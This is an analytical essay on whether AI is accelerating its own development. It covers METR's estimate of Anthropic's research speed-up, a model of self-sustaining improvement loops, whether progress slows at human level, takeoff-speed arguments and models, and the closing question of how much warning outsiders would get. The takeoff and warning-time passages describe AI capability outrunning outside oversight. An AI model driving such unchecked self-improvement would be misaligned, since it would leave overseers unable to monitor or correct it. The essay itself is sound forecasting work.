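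A company used its own models to grade how important those models were to its work. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Models that lead a quarter of the work might save little time if the remaining tasks determine how long the research takes.

Code output has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled but grew by much less than eightfold. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

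The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimates vary with the method and the models included:

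| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The first figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

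METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would then be progressing at twice its old pace with AI and 1.2 times without it. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

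Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores also favour tasks that are easy to verify, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. A doubling on such tasks could come from many small improvements to existing methods, and it doesn't show whether AI has contributed a new way of learning.

### When the loop would sustain itself

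AI can speed up AI research without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

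r · e · c > 1

where r is the return to research, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

They estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that c is about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

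For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength over this period was probably lower.

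This result is compatible with METR's. In this model, if people and compute keep increasing steadily, a loop of strength k multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by at least 1/(1 − k), which is about 2.3 when k is 0.56. The rate of progress could therefore double even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If capability rose by fewer than about five points during that doubling, these estimates would put Anthropic above the threshold. But they came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, and individual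 productivity is not the same as a company's research effort.

Each round of the loop also involves a delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. A laboratory has to generate, evaluate, train and deploy a new system before its researchers can benefit from it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI will help most with the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making models run faster. This could speed up progress temporarily. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Further progress then depends on parts that are harder to test, such as the network's basic design. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

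AI could also advance quickly only in narrow areas, becoming very good at improving algorithms while making slow progress at work that no program can score. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could overcome this limit too. A system optimizing only for its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. That algorithm could learn in fields where neither human text nor an automatic check had been enough.

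## Whether progress slows at human level or passes through it

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop has no term for human ability, so nothing in their model changes when AI reaches human level. If progress slows there, the cause must be how people build and test AI systems.

### The distance from an average person to a genius

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people tend to place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, because they mostly compare people with one another. On a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine, the two would be almost at the same point. Both have brains of the same basic design, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and wrote that progress in AI might not even slow down at human level.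 On this view, AI could take decades to get from the level of a mouse to that of an average person and then pass Einstein soon afterwards.

Most training methods, such as next-token prediction and training against proof checkers, keep rewarding improvement past human level. The exceptions are methods that copy human demonstrations or depend on human graders.

But brains of similar design can perform very differently, just as a car with a broken gearbox performs much worse than a working car of nearly the same design. By the Elo formula, a chess player rated 1,000 would score about one point in 42,000 games against a player rated 2,850, close to the highest rating any person has reached. Katja Grace, a founder of the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued in 2015 that the human range is large when measured by performance at tasks. She and Yudkowsky could both be right, since he compares the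 designs of brains and she compares their performance. Forecasts depend on how much more compute, data and research a machine needs to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts (2020) collected historical data on several tasks:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
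| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Chess and Go are evidence against the idea that machines surpass people almost as soon as they match them. For decades, chess programs could beat some people but not others. Go programs took at most 19 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, and longer to get from there to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

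Image classification programs took less time to cross the human range than to reach it. In the ImageNet test, a person or program has five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. This range is narrower than in fields where experts study for a lifetime, because the trained person has only had some practice with the categories.

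The starting points are also uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* originally aimed to measure similar crossing times but changed its goal, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Without games against beginners and average players, nobody can tell when a program passed them.

The time it takes to cross the human range depends on how fast the field is moving as well as on how wide the range is. Suppose that going from beginner to champion takes a billion times as much effective compute. The crossing takes 60 years if effective compute doubles every two years, but nine at today's growth of about tenfold a year. The long crossings in board games may therefore partly reflect the slower growth of earlier decades. Programs in chess and Go went on to play far better than any person, so these long crossings don't suggest that machines get stuck at the top of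 the range.

### Why several supplies could run short together

The strongest argument for a slowdown starts from the people AI developers rely on. Suppose a million people write about a field, and their skill in it follows a bell curve. About 23,000 of them are more than two standard deviations above the average, 1,350 are more than three above, and 32 are more than four above. The chance that anyone is more than five above is only about one in four.

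The few dozen people at the top of a field write its most advanced texts. They can also set the hardest test questions, grade the best answers and demonstrate the most difficult work. A laboratory that runs short of expert text might normally use expert graders instead, or replace graders with tests, but near the top of the human range all of these run short at once because they depend on the same people.

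This argument predicts a gradual slowdown on the way from competent to world-class, not a sudden stop at one level. The slowdown could be milder than the bell curve implies, because the best people in a field often publish the most, and developers can give their work extra weight or pay them to produce more. The argument applies only while developers depend on people. AlphaStar, for example, started from human games but kept improving through self-play.

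### When the test levels off before the ability does

People who write a test normally need to know the answers, so few tests contain questions that are too hard for every expert. This alone can make steady progress look like a plateau. In a simple model that psychologists use for exams, a system of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))). If a fraction w of the answers in the key are wrong, the expected score is

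score = (1 − w) / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

provided that the system's own mistakes never happen to match the wrong answers in the key. Suppose ability starts at 0 and rises by exactly one unit a year, while 5% of the key is wrong:

| Year | Score on an easier test (d = 0) | Score on a harder test (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 25.5% |
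| 4 | 93.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 69.5% |

The system's ability rises at the same rate throughout, but in the last year it gains one point on the easier test and 22 on the harder one. Someone who saw only the easier test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, and someone who saw only the harder one would conclude that it was speeding up.

Errors in answer keys are common enough to affect test scores. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Once a classifier makes fewer mistakes than the people who labelled the pictures, a higher score may mean only that it has learned to reproduce their errors.

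Researchers can partly get around this with what Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching, which uses systems that have taken more than one test to put many tests on a common scale. Researchers can then use a hard test where an easy one stops being informative, but someone still has to supply the hard test. Genewein and colleagues warn that comparisons with human performance, including the loss on human text, won't distinguish one superhuman system from another. They suggest alternatives such as general data compression or measures of economic productivity. Unsolved mathematical problems are another option, because a proof checker can recognise an answer that nobody knew in advance.

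Scores on a saturated test stay flat whether ability is still rising or has reached a real plateau, so they are not evidence for either side.

### Ways of being past human level

A system that thinks no better than an expert could still outperform people in other ways. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes quality of thought from speed and from the number of minds working together. A system could also surpass people in breadth of knowledge or reliability, since both can improve without any single idea getting better.

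The ceiling argument is mainly about quality and doesn't imply a limit on speed. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can already take in several books in seconds. Copies of a network can also share what they learn directly. If two copies train on different tasks, a program can average the changes to their weights so that each benefits from what the other learned. A human expert has to put the lesson into words, and a colleague has to spend time understanding it.

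The persuasion experiments show why it helps to distinguish between these advantages. AI's lead over human debaters seemed to come from the length and speed of its messages, not from better arguments.

Many weaker thinkers can't always match one stronger one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote, with advice from several strong young players. In chess, every move depends on the ones before it, and a majority can overlook the best move. A crowd does much better when the work divides into independent parts, or when it can recognise the one good answer among thousands. Mathematical proof has both advantages, which may be why OpenAI could use 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

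Speed helps with work that can't be divided among copies. If a proof has a thousand steps and each depends on the last, extra copies can't start on step 500 early, but a system that thinks ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time. Bostrom adds that any of these forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. A limit on quality might therefore be temporary if enough fast expert-level systems could work out how to remove it.

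### From 1,000 systems to 100 million

*From AGI to ASI* includes a thought experiment about what numbers could do, which the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) recounts. Suppose that a laboratory has just built a human-level system and can afford to run 1,000 copies of it. The system itself never improves, but effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. After t years the laboratory can run

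N(t) = 1,000 · 10ᵗ

copies, which is 100 million after five years. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in the whole world in 2018.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious figure, which assumes that spending stays flat while better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed workload to a quarter each year. At that rate, 1,000 copies become about a million in five years. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate that the number of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, which would give almost 10 billion in the same time.

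The real number could be lower, because the laboratory might use much of its new compute for experiments or for training other models. Competition might also force it to run larger models that need more compute per copy, as Genewein and colleagues point out for cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders each have to match the other's best system.

Even a million expert-level systems would far outnumber the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster copies would amount to superintelligence. But they leave open which problems such a group could solve, because copies of one model differ so little.

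### What a halt at human level would require

According to 一色, the June 2026 version of the paper considers it unlikely that progress would stop at exactly human level once AI got there. For that to happen, several of the six bottlenecks it listed would have to stop progress entirely, not just delay it. With low confidence, it expects AI either to stall before reaching human level or to move fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. It doesn't rule out a much faster transition through recursive self-improvement.

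Genewein and colleagues accept that the ability of individual models will stall if AI research hits hard obstacles, because more compute brings diminishing returns without new ideas. But they doubt that progress overall would halt, mainly because groups of AI systems could keep improving as they add members.

Several obstacles are less likely to all stop AI progress at the same level if they have separate causes. If each of three obstacles has a 30% chance of stopping progress at that level, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three do is only 2.7%. If they share a single cause, the chance could be as high as 30%.

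A later version of the paper lists seven bottlenecks, most of them unrelated to human ability. A shortage of money, chips or electricity could stop progress at any level, and so could research that keeps getting harder. But the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem both come from relying on people, the first for concepts and the second for judgement. If neither can be overcome, they could well stop progress near the same level. Their shared cause makes a slowdown near human level more likely than it would be if all seven bottlenecks were unrelated, at least for individual systems in fields where results can't be checked automatically.

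The remaining bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, which Genewein and colleagues think could follow from accidents, misuse or public opposition. People could decide to stop AI at human level even if no training method aims for that level.

### Fields that are already past it

In fields where AI has overtaken the best people, we can check whether its progress slowed at that point. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since the 1980s. The top rating rose from about 1,630 points in 1984 to about 2,800 in 2004, a gain of 58 points a year. A rating of 2,800 is roughly the level of the best human players, although the association's scale doesn't exactly match the human one. By 2018 the top rating was about 3,490, a gain of 50 points a year since 2004.

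Chess programs' ratings were almost flat between 2008 and 2013, but they were already more than 400 points above those of the best people. Some of the small overall slowdown may come from chess itself, because two nearly perfect programs mostly draw, so the better one gains few points.

Progress in Go was much faster, and it didn't slow at the human level either. AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between its matches against the European champion and Lee Sedol, and about 1,100 more by early 2017. AlphaGo Zero added about 200 by that October. The pace stayed above 100 points a month until the program was about 1,000 points stronger than the version that beat Lee, then fell sharply. AlphaZero, which Genewein and colleagues cite as an example of a loop that levels off through diminishing returns, levelled off far above any human player.

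Language models show the same pattern in predicting text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls by about 10% for each tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-3, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, stayed close to this trend. Shlegeris and colleagues' participants predicted text worse than even the smallest GPT-2, so models passed human level somewhere along the curve, without a visible bend.

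These cases are strong evidence against a general law that progress slows at human level. They are much weaker evidence about fields that depend on human judgement, because the training signal in chess, Go and next-word prediction stays accurate beyond human ability. The rules of chess and Go determine the winner at any level of play, and a text contains its real next word whether or not a person could have guessed it. The argument about scarce experts therefore doesn't imply a slowdown in these cases.

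Choosing fields that AI has already mastered also biases the sample. To know that a system has surpassed experts, researchers need a measure that still works at that level, and developers can usually train on that measure. In a field without one, progress might stall near expert level, or it might continue but nobody could prove it.

Persuasion is a useful exception because researchers can measure how far people change their minds without asking an expert to judge the arguments. The 2026 experiments compared AI with people at only one point in time. If researchers repeated them with each new generation of models, limiting the AI to human length and speed, they could see whether the quality of AI arguments keeps improving beyond the level of the best human debaters.

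## What each answer implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability grows once it is near or past human level, could vary widely. AlphaGo Zero, which went from random play to beating every earlier Go program in 40 days, restarted an old argument about it in October 2017.

### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the new Go program as evidence for his side. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any person. DeepMind did this by simplifying the design, and discarded centuries of human Go knowledge in the process. As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had expected such knowledge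 and specialised parts built by many companies to keep any one laboratory from pulling far ahead.

In 2008, Yudkowsky based his case for a very fast rise in AI capability mostly on systems that redesign themselves. AlphaGo Zero did not do this, so he concluded that such a rise doesn't require that kind of self-improvement.

Hanson replied that simple general tools have often produced superhuman performance at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. He argued that broad ability takes complicated combinations of many tools, so finding one more is little evidence that its owner could overtake the whole world economy. He thought that progress, averaged over all fields, had been slow enough that human level might be centuries away.

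Yudkowsky's inference holds only if a simple design is also enough for broad ability, and if other fields give a learner feedback nearly as quickly as Go does. He recognised that his argument depended on the second condition, and wrote that a sceptic would have to claim that the world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker learns slowly, and that AI can't quickly absorb the ones people have already learned. Hanson's inference holds only if no small set of general tools can cover most of the work people do.

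Language models have since provided evidence on both positions. One kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, becomes at least competent in a great many fields, which counts against Hanson's view that breadth requires many specialised parts. But that breadth came from text that people wrote, so human knowledge mattered far more than it had in Go. The models also absorbed that knowledge in months, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The sceptical claim now applies only to facts that nobody has learned yet.

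### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this gradual takeoff would be fast, since doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

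He expects this order of events because people usually build worse versions of an important technology first, and many firms then invest in improving them. Go looks like a counterexample, so in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky he estimated how large the jump had been. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, so it made 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. After correcting for faster hardware and other factors, his best guess was that DeepMind was ten years ahead of the trend.

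Christiano argued that a well-funded laboratory could leap ahead in Go because few people had worked on Go programs, whereas AI as a whole already attracts enormous investment. He accepted that if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, progress would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky answered that investment smooths progress only when partial success is worth something, and that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism doesn't produce even 10% of its impact.

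Christiano's inference therefore holds only if partial versions are useful enough to attract money. Imitation can produce such versions up to human level, since a model that writes like a competent professional is worth paying for. If surpassing human level requires a self-improvement loop that doesn't yet work in most fields, developers may have much less to sell until it does, and progress beyond human level could be more abrupt than progress towards it.

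### Four shapes of growth

Genewein and colleagues describe how the same growth in effective compute could produce very different growth in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute gives only linear growth in ability. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too.

Recursive self-improvement adds the possibility of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with ability. In a simple version, ability A changes by

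dA/dt = k · A^(1 + β)

where k and β are constants. With β at 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With any β above 0, A becomes infinite after a finite time, 1 / (β · k · A₀^β), where A₀ is the starting level. If β and A₀ are 1 and k is 0.1 a year, ability doubles after 5 years, again after 2.5 more, again after 1.25 more, and becomes infinite in year 10. Nothing physical does this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that point.

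Which shape applies depends on what limits learning past human level:

| What turns out to be true | Main input | Growth past human level | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation keeps paying off | Data and compute | Steady, with no change at human level | Base models outpredict specialists |
| Loops are needed and work only in checkable fields | Compute and automatic checks | A steep S-curve in each checkable field, little elsewhere | Rare successes on problems that models normally fail |
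| Loops are needed and depend on physical experiments | Experiments | Slow at first, faster if AI builds the laboratories | A growing backlog of untested proposals |
| AI research removes the ceiling | Research effort, and compute for experiments | Accelerating, then levelling off | Each doubling takes less time than the one before |

More than one row can be true, in different fields or at different times.

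**Imitation keeps adding ability.** Human level would be just another point on the scaling curve, and the pace of progress would depend largely on money. If ability rises by one step for each tenfold increase in effective compute, today's growth gives about one step a year. If spending stopped growing, the pace would fall by about a third, to 0.65 steps a year, for reasons unrelated to human ability. Laboratories would also have to keep finding useful text or get more out of the text they have. Researchers could test this answer by asking successive base models, before any reinforcement learning, to predict the results of unpublished experiments. If larger models beat specialists by growing margins, imitation is still adding ability that people lack.

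**Loops work only where a program can check the answer.** A loop learns slowly while successes are rare, speeds up as they become common, and levels off when few failures remain. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and each month of training triples its odds of success:

| Month | Success with one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
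| 0 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 7.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | 42% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 87% | Nearly 100% |

Testing the model with one attempt per problem would show almost nothing for two months, then a rise to 87% over the next six. Allowing 256 attempts would reveal the coming change from the start. A field with no way to check results would stay near the level that imitation and human judgement can reach until somebody built a check. The timing of that is hard to predict from a trend line.

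**Loops depend on physical experiments.** AI would soon have more good hypotheses than anyone could test, and the embodied bottleneck would then limit progress to the pace of laboratories. That pace could increase. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software feedback loop from two that also involve hardware. In one, AI designs better chip technology, and in the other it also automates chip production. These loops might start more gradually than a software loop but could eventually become very fast. Davidson and his coauthors think effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, equivalent to 20 to 30 years of growth at today's rate. Early signs that experiments had become the limit would include long queues for testing facilities and AI companies buying laboratories.

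**AI research removes the ceiling.** Progress would depend on how much useful research AI systems can do and how many experiments they can run. It would accelerate if better systems improved research faster than research got harder. A strong sign of this would be a series of doublings that each take less time while spending on compute stays level. Another would be a learning method, devised by AI, that needs far fewer examples than any designed by humans. A doubled pace like Anthropic's is not enough evidence, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace.

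### Why needing a loop cuts both ways

If imitation has a ceiling, AI would take longer to pass human level but could progress faster afterwards. More human text would no longer help, so someone would first have to make a self-improvement loop work. A working loop produces its own data, and the supply grows with compute instead of with how much people write. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, and AlphaGo Zero generated that many about every two and a half hours.

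The delay might make takeoff faster. If costs keep falling to a quarter each year, as in the cautious case of Genewein and colleagues, the same money would buy 64 times as much after three years, so a training run that would take a year today would take about six days. This assumes that the work can run in parallel and that only compute limits it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly wrote in December 2025 that takeoff might be extremely fast if the crucial milestones arrive late, because so much compute will have accumulated by then. In his group's model, however, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, because the same assumptions about how quickly AI improves drive both.

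The accumulated compute matters only if progress is waiting on a new idea. When laboratories already have a loop that works a little, they spend more on it every year, so no compute sits waiting for a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to fit this pattern. Kokotajlo thinks its expansion is a plausible reason AI progress sped up after 2024, and he expected the boost to fade. A laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that spending 50-fold by moving chips from other work, but one that already spends half can only double it. After that, the loop can grow only as fast as total compute. On this account, a delay followed by a burst is most likely in fields where no loop works yet.

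### How uneven a takeoff could be

Fast thinking helps a field only as much as thinking limits it. Suppose that 25% of a research cycle can't go any faster and AI makes the rest 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle runs

1 / (0.25 + 0.75/100) ≈ 3.9

times faster. If only 2% of the cycle resists acceleration, it runs about 34 times faster. The shares in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements:

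| Field | Share that can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | Time for ten years' progress, at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2% (people choosing problems) | 34 | 48 | 3.6 months |
| Software | 25% (trials with real users) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 years |
| Laboratory science | 80% (growing cells, running reactions) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 8 years |

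In five years, mathematics would make about 168 years of progress at the old pace, and laboratory science just over six. Making the AI ten times faster again would help mathematicians noticeably but biologists hardly at all. Halving the share of time biologists spend waiting would help them much more, making their work about 2.5 times as fast as it is today.

AI could speed up experimental research. A system that predicts which experiments will fail can skip them, and a laboratory with enough robots can run a hundred tests at once if none depends on another's result. Neither would shorten a test of whether a drug is safe over five years.

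The slowest part of a project that spans several fields limits how much the whole project can speed up. If a project divides its time equally among mathematics, software and laboratory work, it would be only 2.8 times faster overall, based on the figures in the table. World output depends on even more steps that are hard to speed up, such as construction and transport. Christiano's measure could therefore show a slow takeoff even when AI was already far better than people at mathematics.

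### How takeoff models treat human level

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed public model that continues past human level. It follows AI's ability to speed up AI software research through three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a laboratory's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and interpreting the results. In the third, this research no longer needs people, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

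The model defines levels of ability beyond the human range by extrapolating the human scale. AI reaches superintelligence when its lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model extrapolates the value of research taste in the same way. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median has ideas 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, one at nine standard deviations has ideas 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable. This is a bold assumption, because no researcher that far above the median has ever existed to test it against.

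Coding matters less and less in the third stage, because a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually need what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Let b be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten of them, a gain of about a thousandfold, take:

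| Value of b | Time for ten doublings | Place in the model's results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 months | 17% of simulations are at least this fast |
| 1 | 5 years | 38% of simulations have b below 1 |
| 1.2 | 13 years | Median case |

So in the median case, better taste alone doesn't produce runaway growth. Simulated takeoffs are faster than this arithmetic suggests because the model also includes growing compute and some help from coding. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 43% chance of superintelligence arriving within three years of fully automated coding. He raised his own estimate to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated hardware production and the possibility that AI would choose research that needs less compute.

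The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and it has no data ceiling at human level or anywhere else. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would delay the milestones a bit, at least if laboratories can't fully rely on synthetic data. This was one of his reasons for moving his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032. The assumption also affects speed past human level. The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. If imitation produced much of that movement and stops working at the top of the range, the estimate is too high for everything above it, though it could be too low if a self-improvement loop takes over there.

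Older models are less informative about this stretch. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take under a year and a 50% chance of under three, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. The period these odds cover ends roughly where superhuman progress begins. His Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, do continue beyond full automation of AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims their model handles that period well. In the AI Futures Project's outline of the two models, the inputs to research are compute and automated labour, with no separate limit on data.

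The 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues also has no data term, so a shortage of useful data could appear in it only indirectly, as lower returns to research. So none of these models can settle whether human data sets a ceiling. They show how fast AI might improve if there is no ceiling, or if laboratories find a way past it as quickly as they find better algorithms.

### Which case gives the least notice

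Warning time depends on whether observers can measure the main input to AI progress before its effects arrive. If progress comes from steady gains through imitation, they would have plenty of warning, since they can see from chip orders and data centres, years ahead, how much compute AI laboratories will have. If progress depends on experiments, they would have even more warning in the physical sciences, because nobody can build thousands of research facilities unnoticed. A self-improvement loop in a field where results are easy to check can surprise people in that field within months, but people outside it would still have time to react.

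Takeoff would come with the least warning if AI research removed the ceiling after a period of apparent stagnation. Flat scores would have persuaded many people that the limit was real. At first, only one laboratory would have the new learning method, and it would already own the chips to exploit it. With b at 0.7 and a first doubling of six months, nobody could tell that doublings were getting shorter until the second one ended, after about ten months. By then research would be running four times as fast as at the start. The next eight doublings, a further 256-fold gain, would take about nine months. If outsiders could test systems only four months after the laboratory built them, they would have about five months left before those eight doublings were complete.

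Economic statistics would probably give warning too late, since a laboratory can speed up its own research without selling anything. Benchmarks may also fail. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would soon be unable to keep measuring AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, because longer tasks cost so much to build and test on people. By May 2026 METR was calling its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kokotajlo would prefer a high-quality study every six months of how much AI speeds up programmers. Such studies would give earlier warning than economic statistics, but they depend on access to the most advanced systems. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because the company opened its internal data, and no law obliges a laboratory to do the same during a takeoff.
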